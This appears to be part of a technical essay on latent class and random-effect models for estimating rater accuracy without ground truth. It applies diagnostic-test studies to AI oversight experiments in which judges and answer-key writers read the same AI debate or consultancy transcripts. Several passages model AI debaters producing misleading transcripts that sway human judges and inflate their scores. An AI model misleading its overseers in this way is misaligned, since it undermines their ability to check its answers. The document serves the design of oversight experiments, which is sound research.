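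With only one exposed judge and one exposed key writer, the random effect adds nothing to the covariance model. The data can determine at most one correlation between the two in each class, and many pairs of loadings produce the same correlation. Loadings of 0.75 and 1.51 fit exactly as well as 1 and 1. The random effect starts to help when more people have read the transcript. With three judges and a key writer, the data have 15 free proportions, and a model with a covariance for each pair has 21 unknowns. The random effect model has 11 unknowns if the four raters share one loading in each class.

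*randomLCA* (Beath, 2017) models the reports of five dentists who examined the same 3,869 X-rays for tooth decay. All five reported decay in 100 X-rays. A two-class model with independent errors predicted 58 such cases. Adding a random effect, a single number shared by the five readings of each X-ray, raised the prediction to 102.

However, the model that scored best on Beath's criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, had no separate classes for diseased and healthy teeth. It placed every tooth on one continuous scale, and each dentist had a different threshold for calling a tooth diseased. The dentists' answers alone didn't require two classes, though an oversight researcher has good reason to insist on them because a two-option question has a right and a wrong answer.

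### How dependent raters outvote an independent one

A model that ignores a shared transcript underestimates the accuracy of blind raters, sometimes enough to reverse the ranking. Two of the judges from the earlier example are each 75% accurate, and their errors have a covariance of 0.0441. A blind expert is 90% accurate and errs independently of both. The judges agree with each other on 71.3% of questions, and each agrees with the expert on 70%.

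If an analyst assumes that all three raters err independently, these agreement rates imply accuracies of 83% for the judges and 81% for the expert. The expert, who is the most accurate of the three, therefore appears to be the least accurate.

*Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) explains why this happens. It derives the exact estimates for three tests and shows that they depend only on the associations between pairs of results and among all three. If some of the association comes from something other than the truth, the estimates are unjustified.

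Keddie and colleagues' simulation of four blood tests and a culture test shows how well a random effect corrects this. One random effect influenced all four blood tests but not the culture test, much as a transcript would influence four exposed raters but not a blind expert. For each of four patterns of dependence, they simulated 1,000 data sets of 500 patients, half of them diseased, and fitted several models to each. They used the logistic curve in place of Φ.

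This table gives the share of 95% intervals that contained the culture test's true specificity:

| Where the blood tests were dependent | Model assuming independence | Model with dependence among the diseased | Model with dependence in both classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients only | 8.3% | 96.9% | 96.7% |
| Both classes | 12.5% | 97.8% | 97.3% |

The independence model underestimates the culture test's accuracy because the test detects diseased patients whom all four blood tests miss. The same error occurs in an oversight experiment when A is the true answer but a misleading transcript has persuaded four readers to answer B. The blind expert answers A, and the analyst concludes that the expert was wrong.

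Adding dependence to the wrong class doesn't help. When only the diseased had dependent results, a model with dependence among the healthy did no better than the independence model, at 8.4%. When only the healthy had dependent results, the problem was instead with the culture test's sensitivity, which the independence model's intervals covered 81% of the time. Debaters can mislead readers on questions in either class, so an oversight model needs a loading in both.

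Keddie and colleagues recommend modelling the dependence even when researchers are unsure it exists. When the tests were in fact independent, allowing for dependence among the diseased reduced precision by no more than 2%. Allowing for it in both classes made the estimates for the culture test noticeably less precise. That model also failed convergence checks on 3% to 13% of data sets, depending on the pattern, and the team left those data sets out of their results.

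Cerullo and colleagues attribute these failures to how Keddie and colleagues wrote the model, which makes the patients' unobserved numbers hard to sample. They recommend rewriting the model.

They also criticise setting priors on the loadings without working out what correlations those priors imply. Keddie and colleagues' prior gives a median correlation of 0.23 between two tests, with a 95% range from 0 to 0.82. Dendukuri and Joseph's supposedly vague prior, which makes every loading between 0 and 5 equally likely, gives a median of 0.78. An experimenter who used it would be assuming a strong shared influence before seeing any answers.

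### The choice of model in real data

Keddie and colleagues also reanalysed tests on 320 feverish patients in Thailand for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. As in the simulation, there were four blood tests and a culture test, but here nobody knew the true answers. All the models assumed that the culture test never gives a false positive. They differed only in which blood tests could be dependent, and among which patients:

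| Dependence between blood tests | Estimated sensitivity of culture | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 53–69% |
| Among the diseased | 60% | 52–69% |
| Among the healthy | 74% | 59–97% |
| In both classes | 67% | 57–79% |

The estimate therefore varied by 14 percentage points depending on an assumption about the other tests. The blood tests' estimates also changed. One test's estimated specificity was 76% under independence and 62% when the model allowed the tests' results to be dependent in healthy people.

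The data helped only partly in choosing between the models. All five tests were positive for 69 patients, whereas the independence model predicted 49 and the model with dependence in both classes predicted 65. The latter also had the best predictive score, but the models with dependence in only one class scored nearly as well, and their estimates for culture were 60% and 74%. If the culture test were a blind key writer, the answers would narrow the range of plausible values for the writer's accuracy but not determine it.

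### Misleading transcripts do not follow a bell curve

All these models assume that t is normally distributed. That is plausible for the severity of an illness, which varies gradually from patient to patient. But if most transcripts are ordinary and a few fool nearly everyone, questions fall into two clusters, with little in between.

Return to judges who err on 18% of ordinary transcripts and 88% of misleading ones, with one transcript in ten misleading. Three of them will all be wrong on

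0.9 × 0.18³ + 0.1 × 0.88³ = 7.3%

of questions, compared with 0.25³ = 1.6% if their errors were independent. A normal random effect can match the judges' overall error rate and their pairwise covariance exactly, with a loading of about 0.81. But it gets the numbers for three judges wrong. Out of 1,000 questions one expects:

| Judges wrong | Two kinds of transcript | Normal random effect | Independent errors |
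|---|---|---|---|
| None | 496 | 512 | 422 |
| One | 331 | 284 | 422 |
| Two | 100 | 146 | 141 |
| All three | 73 | 58 | 16 |

The normal model is much better than the independence model, but it spreads the judges' shared mistakes over many moderately difficult questions. As a result, it predicts too many two-to-one splits and too few unanimous errors.

The key writer is a bigger problem for the model. In the same example, the key is wrong on 100 of the 1,000 questions, and each judge shares 75 of those mistakes. No loading for the key writer can reproduce this if the judges' loadings stay the same. Even an infinite loading, which makes the key wrong on exactly the 100 questions with the most misleading values of t, gives only about 70 mistakes shared with each judge. The fitted model must therefore either overstate the dependence between the judges or understate the dependence between judge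 and key, and it is the dependence between judge and key that inflates the score.

In 2004, Albert and Dodd proposed a *finite mixture* model, which uses clusters in place of the bell curve. As Koukounari and colleagues explain, some diseased patients are so clearly ill that every test detects them, and some healthy patients are so clearly healthy that every test clears them. On the remaining patients, each test can err, independently of the others. If η is the share of diseased patients whom every test detects and w is a test's accuracy on the other diseased patients, the test's sensitivity is η + (1 − η)w. The tests' errors are dependent overall because they all fall on the same harder group.

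Albert and Dodd's special group contains the questions that everybody gets right, whereas the concern with misleading transcripts is a group that almost everybody gets wrong. Fitted to the same three judges, their model predicts unanimous errors on only 45 questions, fewer than the model with a normal random effect predicts. It also predicts that a judge and the key share 43 mistakes instead of 75.

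A mixture suited to transcripts would set t to 0 for an ordinary transcript and 1 for a misleading one, and keep the formula Φ(a + b·t). The judge's loading would then be about −2.1 and the key writer's about −3.0, since a misleading transcript makes a correct answer less likely. If each rater's error rates can differ across the four combinations of true answer and transcript type, J raters give 4J + 3 unknowns. Four raters therefore give 19 unknowns and 15 proportions, while five give 23 unknowns and 31 proportions.

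Nobody has shown that real transcripts fall into such distinct clusters. Persuasiveness probably varies within each cluster as well, and with few raters it is usually difficult to tell a bell curve from a mixture by comparing how well they fit.

### A separate correlation for every pair

The multivariate probit model keeps the bell curve but gives every pair of raters its own correlation. As in the derivation above, each rater has an unobserved total for each question and answers A when that total is above zero. The latent trait model is a special case in which the loadings determine all the correlations, which must be positive. With five raters, five loadings determine ten correlations in each class.

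Cerullo and colleagues compared the two models, along with one that assumes independence, on simulated data from five tests. One fifth of the cases were diseased. In some data sets the correlations followed the latent trait pattern, and in others they were uneven, ranging from 0.10 to 0.65 among the diseased. The table gives results for 3,000 cases. Each figure is the sum of the typical errors in sensitivity and specificity, in percentage points, and the ranges cover the different priors they tried.

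| Dependence in the data | Sensitivities | Independence | Latent trait | Multivariate probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55–70% | 2.9 | 3.3–3.8 | 3.7–5.3 |
| Latent trait pattern | 55–70% | 12.4 | 5.6–7.2 | 5.9–6.8 |
| Uneven | 55–70% | 9.3 | 13.3–13.7 | 4.2–6.1 |
| Latent trait pattern | 86–92.5% | 5.8 | 4.3–6.0 | 3.3–5.0 |
| Uneven | 86–92.5% | 5.6 | 10.3–14.5 | 3.5–5.2 |

When the correlations were uneven, the latent trait model did worse than assuming independence. With 300 cases and the lower sensitivities, its error was between 11.1 and 12.4. The error rose with 3,000 cases because the estimates clustered more tightly around the wrong values. The loadings affect the accuracies as well as the correlations, so a wrong loading distorts both.

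Cerullo and colleagues conclude that researchers should prefer the multivariate probit model. The case for using it in an oversight experiment is good but weaker than the table suggests. With only 300 cases, its advantage was smaller, and on the uneven data with high sensitivities, several versions of all three models were about equally accurate. Their latent trait model also gave every test a loading, including one that was nearly independent of the rest, whereas an oversight researcher who knows which raters are blind can fix those raters' loadings at zero. The priors for the nearly independent test were centred close to its true accuracy, which helped every model. The paper is also unfinished, with placeholders for some references.

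The example with three judges and a key writer supports their argument. On the unobserved scale, the correlation is about 0.39 between two judges and 0.69 between a judge and the key writer. No set of loadings can produce both correlations, but a multivariate probit model can. That model would correctly predict how often each pair makes the same mistake. It would still predict 58 unanimous errors by the judges instead of 73, because it also assumes a bell curve.

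The multivariate probit model has as many unknowns as the fixed-effect model with every pair dependent (31 for five raters), so its estimates depend heavily on the priors.

### Difficulty and influence in the same number

So far t has stood for the transcript's influence alone. A fuller model would give each question two unobserved numbers, u for how hard the question is and v for how its transcript affects readers. An exposed rater then answers A with probability

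Φ(a + d·u + b·v),

and a blind rater with probability Φ(a + d·u).

If each question has only one transcript, every exposed rater on that question has the same u and v. If the ratio of d to b is also the same for all of these raters, the model can't distinguish d·u + b·v from a single normal variable with loading √(d² + b²). In the earlier table, a loading of 1 could come entirely from difficulty, entirely from the transcript, or from a mixture such as d = 0.6 and b = 0.8.

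The exposed raters' answers would be the same whether the loading came entirely from the transcript or entirely from question difficulty, but the right remedy would differ. Blinding the key writer would reduce the shared mistakes from 59 per 1,000 questions to 25 if the loading came from the transcript, but would have no effect if it came from difficulty.

This also weakens the rule that blind raters have no loading, because their loading on difficulty may not be zero even though their loading on the transcript is. An analyst who sets both to zero will treat mistakes that blind and exposed raters share on hard questions as agreement about the truth. Assuming independence is reasonable for a culture test and a blood test because they work by different mechanisms, but less so for two experts answering the same obscure question, even if only one of them has the transcript.

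Beath describes a two-level model that could separate the influence of a question's difficulty from that of the transcript. He uses it for infants whose symptoms doctors recorded repeatedly over two years. Each child has one unobserved number that stays the same throughout and another that changes from period to period. In an oversight experiment, questions would replace children, and the transcripts about each question would replace periods. People who read different transcripts about a question would share only its difficulty, while people who read the same transcript would share both influences. Comparing the two groups would show how much the transcript adds. The experimenter would need at least two independently generated transcripts for each question.

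## Why answers to one shared transcript cannot reveal its influence

If each question has only one transcript, the readers' answers may contain no sign that the transcript influenced them. A latent class model can then fit those answers perfectly and still overstate the readers' accuracy. In the simplest example, three judges and a key writer all read the same transcript for each question.

### The same answers from better and worse transcripts

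Each transcript favours one of the two answers, and it favours the true one with probability q. Each reader picks the favoured answer with probability 0.9, independently of the other readers. The experimenter shuffles the options, so A is the true answer on half of the questions and the favoured answer on half.

A reader is right after following a transcript that favours the truth or rejecting one that doesn't, so

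accuracy = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q).

This is 0.90 if the transcripts always favour the truth, 0.86 if q is 0.95, and 0.78 if q is 0.85.

But q has no effect on how often each pattern of answers occurs. All four readers answer A with probability 0.9⁴ if the transcript favours A, and with probability 0.1⁴ if it favours B. Half of the transcripts favour A, however often they are right to. With J readers, the probability of a pattern in which a particular k of them answer A is

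½ × 0.9ᵏ × 0.1ᴶ⁻ᵏ + ½ × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9ᴶ⁻ᵏ.

The truth is missing from this formula because it can affect the answers only through the transcript. For four readers and 10,000 questions, one expects:

| Readers who answer A | Questions | A is true, if q = 1 | A is true, if q = 0.95 | A is true, if q = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3,281 | 99.98% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| 3 | 1,476 | 98.8% | 93.9% | 84.1% |
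| 2 | 486 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1,476 | 1.2% | 6.1% | 15.9% |
| 0 | 3,281 | 0.02% | 5.0% | 15.0% |

An experimenter who doesn't know the true answers sees only the first two columns, which are the same in all three cases.

The agreement score also doesn't depend on q, because a judge matches the key when both follow the transcript or both reject it, which happens on 82% of questions. That score overstates the judge's accuracy by 4 points if q is 0.85 and understates it by 4 points if q is 0.95. The error covariance between judge and key is 0.082 in the first case and 0.030 in the second, but the answers don't show which case applies.

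### What the model's class stands for

A latent class model that assumes independent errors fits this table exactly. Any two readers agree on 82% of questions, so the product of their margins is 0.64, each margin is √(0.64 × 0.64 / 0.64) = 0.8, and each reader's estimated accuracy is 0.90. This is how often each reader picks the answer the transcript favours, because the model has sorted the questions by that answer rather than by the correct one.

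The exact formulas for three raters show how this happens. Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, an early version of *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance*, derived them under the assumption that errors are independent. Let p₁ be the share of questions on which rater 1 answers A, and s₁₂ the covariance between the answers of raters 1 and 2 over all questions, without holding the truth fixed. The estimated sensitivity of rater 1 is

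p₁ + √(s₁₂ × s₁₃ / s₂₃) × √((1 − π) / π).

A rater whose answers were unrelated to the truth would have a sensitivity of p₁. The second term raises the estimate when the rater's answers correlate with the other raters' answers, because under independence such correlation can arise only if all their answers depend on the truth. In the example, p₁ and π are ½. Two readers both answer A on 41% of questions, so each covariance is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16, and the estimate is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The readers' answers correlate because they read the same transcript, but the formula raises the estimate as if the correlation came from accuracy.

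With three raters, no degrees of freedom remain to test the assumption of independence. Pepe and Janes therefore caution strongly against using latent class analysis with only three tests.

They also had data with which to check the estimates. Three hearing tests on 666 subjects came with a reliable measurement of who was really impaired:

| Test | Sensitivity, model | Sensitivity, true | Specificity, model | Specificity, true |
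|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 66.4% | 87.1% | 59.9% |
| 2 | 76.2% | 62.5% | 86.7% | 64.0% |
| 3 | 89.8% | 75.1% | 68.8% | 46.3% |

The model's probabilities for individual subjects were also far too extreme. For those who tested positive on all three tests, it gave a 99.2% probability of impairment, but only 63.3% were impaired. For those who tested negative on all three, it gave 0.9%, but 23.5% were impaired. In the example with transcripts, the model would give a 99.98% probability to any answer that all four readers chose, even if only 85% of those answers were true.

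*When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?* (Spencer, 2008) gives a general condition for this kind of overstatement, based on a result from Uebersax (1988). If the raters' answers depend on the true class only through the class the model finds, and each rater identifies the model's class at least as well as chance, then the error rates the model estimates can't be higher than the true ones.

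The example meets the proof's conditions exactly. When B is true, a reader wrongly answers A with probability 0.1 if the transcript favours B and 0.9 if it favours A. If the transcript favours B on a fraction q of these questions, the true error rate is the weighted average 0.1q + 0.9(1 − q), which can't be lower than 0.1. With q at 0.85, it is 0.22.

Spencer splits the total error of an estimate into sampling error, error from a badly specified model or a badly chosen sample, and what he calls *invalidity*, the gap between error rates for U and error rates for V. In the example, when q is 0.85, the estimated error rate of 0.10 is 12 percentage points too low, entirely because of invalidity. Adding questions would reduce only the sampling error.

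One of Spencer's cases, from a survey by Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau, is close to the situation of a shared transcript. The survey asked 954 University of Maryland graduates about their bad grades, using three different wordings, and checked the answers against official records. The model estimated that 2.1%, 45.1% and 1.2% of people who had received a D or an F failed to admit it under the three wordings. The records showed 26.2%, 59.0% and 25.0%. These numbers imply that about 60% of the graduates had a bad grade, but the model estimated 45%. Presumably, many of those who hid or forgot a bad grade did so under all three wordings, so the model counted them as people who never had one.

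A judge and a jury also hear the same evidence. Gastwirth and Sinclair used a latent class model on 411 burglary and car theft trials from the 1950s in which both had given a verdict. They estimated that judges wrongly acquitted 1.2% of guilty defendants and juries 19.2%. Nobody knows the true figures. Spencer points out that "guilty" can mean that the evidence proves guilt or that the defendant committed the crime. If the model's "guilty" class is closer to the first meaning, its error rates don't count the mistakes made when the evidence misled both judge and jury. Those rates might suit an appeal court, but an oversight experimenter needs error rates measured against the truth.

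### More readers, more questions, more parameters

The formula for the table holds for any number of readers, so recruiting more of them doesn't help. With more readers, their majority vote would converge on the favoured answer and, by Dietrich and List's theorem, be right 85% of the time when q is 0.85. More questions would only make the estimate of 0.90 more precise.

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of methods for combining the labels of many annotators, gives conditions under which three annotators are enough for a latent class model to have a unique solution. The example satisfies these conditions, and its unique solution is an accuracy of 0.90. This guarantees only that no other accuracies fit the data under the assumption of independence, so the model's classes may still not be the true ones.

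Comparing different groups of raters doesn't expose the problem either. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) reports experiments in which four classifiers had only weakly correlated errors whenever every group of three gave consistent estimates. In the example, every group of three gives the same estimate, 0.90, yet the correlation between two readers' errors is 0.48 when q is 0.85.

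Adding a random effect would not reveal the transcript's influence. A random effect accounts for agreement that the classes leave unexplained, and once the classes are the favoured answers, they leave none. With four equally accurate readers, the table is consistent only with each reader having either a 0.9 or a 0.1 chance of answering A on every question. A normal random effect with any loading above zero would spread those chances out and produce too many two-to-two splits, so the best-fitting loading is exactly zero.

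The model in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) also misses the transcript's influence, although it allows for correlation between a language model's repeated ratings of one item. Estimating that correlation requires five ratings instead of three. With five readers from the example, the estimated correlation would be zero.

Covariances also fail, because a model with enough of them, including terms for groups of three and four readers, can fit the answers equally well under different assumptions about the readers. It can treat them as 78% accurate and often erring together, which is the real situation, as 86% accurate and erring together less, or as 90% accurate and erring together no more than chance predicts. Only the prior distribution can favour one of these over another. The shrinkage priors that Okkaoglu and colleagues tested in 2026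 pull dependence terms towards zero, so they would favour 90%.

A mixture model with ordinary and misleading transcripts can't determine q either, because questions where A is true and the transcript is ordinary produce the same answers as questions where B is true and the transcript is misleading. The model can separate questions whose readers mostly answer A from those whose readers mostly answer B, but it can't determine how many in the first group are there because of a misleading transcript.

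### When the assumptions don't hold exactly

The example assumes that A is true on half of the questions. Suppose instead that A is true on 70% of them and that q is 0.85 whichever answer is true. The transcripts then favour A on 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 64% of questions, and the model would estimate the share of A answers at 64%. An experimenter who knew that the true share was 70% could calculate q from the two figures. With 500 questions, though, the result would be uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction, and it would be wrong if transcripts misled readers more often when one answer was true than when the other was. Experimenters also have good reasons to shuffle the options, which removes this clue.

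The example also assumes that nobody resists a misleading transcript. Suppose the key writer still follows truthful transcripts 90% of the time but follows misleading ones only 30% of the time, while the judges follow both kinds 90% of the time. With q at 0.85, the key writer is right on 87% of questions and each judge on 78%. The model still fits perfectly, but it estimates the judges' accuracy at 90% and the key writer's at 81%. It counts the key writer's resistance as error, and nothing in the data looks wrong because nobody else departs from the transcript on the same questions. The model would likewise underestimate a single blind rater who is right 80% of the time, putting their accuracy at 71%. With two such raters, their agreement on questions where the transcript misled everyone else would start to show in the data.

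Spencer's inequality doesn't cover the key writer in this case, because their answers now depend on the truth as well as on what the transcript favours. Spencer also constructs a more extreme failure, in which an observed feature of each case completely determines the raters' answers and is related to the truth even within a latent class. The model's estimate of the false-positive rate is then close to 100%, while the true rate is about 50%.

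If every reader resists misleading transcripts a little, the answers do change. If all four readers follow misleading transcripts 60% of the time instead of 90%, with q still at 0.85, their true accuracy is 82.5%, but the independence model estimates 87%. The readers split two against two on 93 of 1,000 questions, whereas the model predicts 79. A chi-squared test designed for this symmetric case would detect the misfit about 60% of the time with 1,000 questions, but only about 11% with 100.

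Transcripts may also vary in how persuasive they are, whether or not they are right. A random effect can capture this variation and have a loading well above zero. But the effect describes variation around the favoured answer, so a good fit and a sensible loading don't show how often that answer is true.

### Finding out which raters are dependent

When only some raters share errors, the data contain more evidence of the sharing. The usual way to look for that evidence is to fit a model that assumes independence and check where it fits badly. Okkaoglu and colleagues tested this approach in a 2024 simulation of four tests, the first two of which had dependent errors among diseased patients. They varied the sample size, the prevalence, the tests' accuracies and the strength of the dependence, for a total of 504 settings with 1,000 data sets each.

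They used three checks. A *residual correlation plot* shows, for each pair of tests, the difference between the observed correlation and the one the model predicts. The χ² and G² statistics compare observed and predicted counts, either for all patterns of results together or for one pair of tests at a time. The table gives the share of data sets in which each check found a problem:

| Check | Any misfit | Misfit for tests 1 and 2 (dependent) | Misfit for tests 3 and 4 (independent) |
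|---|---|---|---|
| Residual correlation plot | 74.3% | 12.1% | 64.9% |
| G² | 64.5% | 10.3% | 49.7% |
| χ² | 67.5% | 10.3% | 49.5% |

The checks therefore missed the dependence in a quarter to a third of data sets, and when they found a misfit, they usually flagged the wrong pair. When the correlation between the first two tests rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the plots flagged the right pair less often (from 15.3% to 9.2%) and the wrong pair more often (from 54.8% to 74.3%). With 500 cases, more than most oversight experiments have, they found a misfit in only 58.5% of data sets.

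Okkaoglu and colleagues explain why the misfit appears in the wrong pairs with an example in which every sensitivity and specificity is 0.9. If all errors were independent, each pair of tests would agree 82% of the time. Dependence between the first two tests raises their agreement to 87%. The fitted model predicts 86% for that pair by overestimating the accuracy of those two tests and underestimating that of the other two. The misfit therefore appears between the other two, which the model predicts will agree 79% of the time but which really agree 82% of the time.

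In an oversight experiment, tests 1 and 2 could be a judge and a key writer who have read the transcript, and tests 3 and 4 could be two blind raters. An analyst who trusted these checks would often conclude that the blind raters were the ones with shared errors. Adding a covariance for the blind raters would not account for the real dependence between the judge and the key writer.

Because the model did not account for the dependence between the two tests, it overestimated their sensitivities by a median of 9.4 points across all settings, and its 95% intervals for them contained the true value only about 18% of the time. With 5,000 cases, that share fell to about 5% because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

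In a few settings, where the two independent tests were much more accurate than the dependent ones, the plots flagged the right pair every time, but the estimates there were already nearly unbiased. Okkaoglu and colleagues advise researchers to use what they know about how the tests work when choosing the dependence terms, and not to rely on these checks alone. They simulated only one dependent pair, and only among the diseased. If all four raters have read the same transcript, as in the example at the start of this section, the checks have no misfit to find, and any alarms they raised would be false.

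### Models that fit alike and give different accuracies

An analyst who knows that errors are dependent still has to choose how to model the dependence. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that the wrong choice biases the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, and that with few tests, comparing how well the models fit may not reveal which is wrong. They found this in simulations and real data and also derived it for very large samples, so the problem isn't limited to small studies.

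Koukounari and colleagues compared a normal random effect with the finite mixture model, in which some cases are so clear that every test gets them right. They reported that the two models gave substantially different accuracy estimates and were typically very difficult to tell apart with ten or fewer tests. Oversight experiments rarely have more than ten people answering each question. Erosheva and Joutard later had the same difficulty in their simulations.

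Two explanations can fit the same answers equally well. In the example of readers who resist misleading transcripts, 15% of transcripts were misleading, and readers followed them 60% of the time. Suppose instead that no transcript is misleading, but 15% argue weakly for the true answer, and readers follow those 60% of the time. The answers have exactly the same distribution, but the readers' accuracy is 85.5% rather than 82.5%. An analyst with good reason to think that debaters sometimes win with the wrong answer might prefer the lower figure, but that reason would have to come from outside the data.

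Albert and Dodd later found that if researchers know the true status of even a small percentage of cases, the estimates hardly depend on the assumed form of dependence, according to a summary by the NIH, the US medical research agency. Koukounari and colleagues, who studied tests for a parasitic disease, concluded that such verified cases are necessary when prevalence is low. The correlated-ratings model in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* also needs some verified labels to identify a rater who is usually wrong.

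In the example with four readers, verifying the answers to 100 randomly chosen questions would usually be enough to distinguish an accuracy of 78% from the model's 90%, but not 86% from 90%. Whoever verifies them must not have relied on the transcript.

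## Designs that keep key writers and judges apart

When key writers and judges all read the same transcript, their answers can't show how it influenced them, so the experimenter has to control who reads it. The experimenter can keep it from all the key writers, or let only some of them read it and measure how the answers differ.

### A key that predates the transcripts

The simplest protection is to finish the answer key before the AI writes any arguments, so that the arguments can't mislead the key writer. Most published oversight experiments do this by reusing existing question sets.

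The protection lasts only as long as the key stays fixed. If a researcher corrects an answer because a debater objected to it, that answer no longer predates the transcript. Dropping questions can have a similar effect, as the clinicians' filter in *FindTheFlaws* may have done. Experimenters can avoid both problems by keeping a dated copy of the key and scoring judges against it, even if they also report scores against a corrected version. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) similarly recommends that makers of software that marks suspicious areas on medical images fix their scoring process before the evaluation begins.

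The key can also influence the transcript. If experimenters tell each debater whether the key supports its side, and a debater who believes it has the truth argues more confidently, the judge is more likely to be wrong on questions where the key is wrong. The debaters and judges should therefore work without the key. *EDIT-B consortium*, a study of a blood test for bipolar disorder at four sites in Spain, France and Denmark, reports separation in both directions. An outside laboratory ran the test without knowing the clinicians' diagnoses, and the clinicians did not know the test results.

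Even when judges and key writers are completely separated, they can share an error that existed before the key and the transcript. An expert may have learned a mistake from a textbook, and the model may have learned it from text based on the same book. The covariance formula for misleading transcripts also works here, with m as the share of questions that involve such a mistake. If m is 2%, and the mistake raises the judge's error rate by 50 percentage points and the key writer's by 90, the covariance is 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.009. This adds nearly two percentage points to the judge's score.

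### Two blind key writers

With one blind key writer, the experimenter still doesn't know the key's accuracy, which is needed to correct for an imperfect key. Adding a second blind key writer can provide this figure.

Suppose that the two writers are equally accurate, that they err independently, and that A and B are each the true answer on half of the questions. As before, 2 × agreement − 1 is then the product of two raters' margins (2a − 1 for a rater with accuracy a). If the writers agree on 82% of questions, the product is 0.64, so each margin is 0.8 and each writer is 0.90 accurate. Now suppose that judges who have read the transcripts agree with these writers on 72.4% of questions. Then

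0.8 × (2aJ − 1) = 2 × 0.724 − 1 = 0.448,

so 2aJ − 1 is 0.56 and the judges' accuracy is 0.78.

These figures match the earlier example, in which 15% of transcripts favoured the wrong answer. Two blind writers are enough to recover the accuracy that could not be estimated from the readers' own answers.

Once the judges' accuracy is known, the error covariance between two of them can be calculated as before. It is half the difference between their observed agreement (82% of questions) and the agreement expected from independent errors (65.7%), or 0.082.

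With 500 questions, the agreement rate between a judge and a blind writer has a standard error of √(0.724 × 0.276 / 500) = 0.020. Dividing by 0.8 gives a standard error of about 0.025 for the judge's accuracy, if we treat the writers' accuracy as known. Estimating the writers' accuracy from the same 500 questions hardly changes the standard error. The 95% interval for the judge's accuracy runs from about 0.73 to 0.83, which rules out 0.90. With 100 questions, it would run from about 0.67 to 0.89, which barely excludes 0.90.

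The writers don't need to be equally accurate. If one were right 95% of the time and the other 85%, they would agree on 81.5% of questions, and the calculation would give the judges an accuracy of 0.782 instead of 0.78. When the writers differ more, the formula for three independent raters gives separate accuracies for each writer and the judge.

The calculation depends on the blind writers not sharing errors for other reasons, such as a question that is hard for everyone or a common textbook mistake. In every row of the table below, the writers are 90% accurate and the judges 78%. In the first row, errors are independent. In the second, the two writers share 40 mistakes per 1,000 questions instead of the 10 expected by chance. In the third, each judge also shares 30 more mistakes with each writer than expected by chance.

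| Extra shared mistakes | Writers agree with each other | Judges agree with writers | Estimated accuracy of writers | Estimated accuracy of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 72.4% | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Between the writers | 88% | 72.4% | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Between writers, and between judges and writers | 88% | 78.4% | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The judges' scores can be too low or too high, and an experimenter who sees only the agreement rates can't tell which row applies. A third blind writer helps only if they don't make the same mistakes as the other two. Choosing writers with different training and asking them to name a source for each answer would probably help more, because the experimenter could then see when two answers come from the same source.

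The writers also have to record their answers before discussing them. Medical studies that use expert panels often skip this step. *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (2013) reviewed 81 studies in which at least two experts decided each patient's diagnosis. Panels decided by group discussion in 51 studies and by combining individual assessments in 17. Only 17 of the 81 studies reported how reproducible the diagnoses were. If a panel records only a joint answer, researchers can't use agreement between its members to estimate its accuracy. The readers in Baltay and colleagues' knee X-ray study avoided this by grading the images separately before meeting to settle disagreements.

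### A separate transcript for each reader

Key writers sometimes have to read AI arguments, for instance to check each step of the reasoning. The experimenter can then generate a new transcript for them instead of using the judge's. This keeps a mistake that happens to appear in one transcript from misleading both the key writer and the judge, but it doesn't help with mistakes that the model makes whenever it discusses the question.

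How much this helps depends on how misleading transcripts are spread across questions. Let r be the probability that a newly generated transcript on a given question is misleading. Some questions may have a high r and others a low one. For a judge and a key writer who read different transcripts,

covariance = Var(r) × (j₁ − j₀) × (k₁ − k₀),

where Var(r) is the variance of r across questions and the other two factors are, as before, the rises in the judge's and the key writer's error rates. When both read the same transcript, Var(r) gives way to m(1 − m). The next table uses the earlier rises of 0.70 and 0.80 and assumes that 10% of all transcripts are misleading:

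| Where misleading transcripts occur | Var(r) | Covariance with separate transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| On every question, 10% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| On one question in five, half of the time | 0.04 | 0.022 |
| On one question in ten, every time | 0.09 | 0.050 |

In the last row, separate transcripts don't help, because the covariance is the same as with a shared one. Open consultancy may be close to this case because, as the 2026 study of AI committees found, repeated samples from one model tend to err together. Chance plays a larger role in debate, since the winner may depend on which debater happens to notice a flaw. But if one misleading argument for a question is much better than the rest, debaters will probably keep finding it. Using a different model for the key writer's transcript might reduce the overlap but probably wouldn't remove it, since different models' errors are also correlated.

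Beath's two-level model suggests comparing judges who read the same transcript with judges who read different ones. This comparison shows how much the particular transcript adds to the judges' shared errors. It doesn't separate a hard question from a bad argument that the AI always makes, since both mislead readers of different transcripts. Answers from blind readers, who don't see the arguments, can help separate the two because only the question's difficulty affects them.

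Separate transcripts also make each additional judge more informative. In the example where judges are 78% accurate and the covariance between judges who share a transcript is 0.082, three judges per question sharing a transcript give about as precise an estimate of accuracy as 1.5 judges with independent errors.

When an experiment compares protocols, a judge who has read the debate about a question should not judge the consultancy about it soon afterwards, if at all. Reviewers of medical studies that compare several tests can check for problems of this kind with QUADAS-C, which includes questions about whether each patient had all the tests or a randomly assigned one, and whether the people interpreting one test knew the results of the others. For studies in which doctors read the same images more than once, the FDA recommends at least four weeks between sessions so that they don't answer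 from memory.

### Random assignment of key writers

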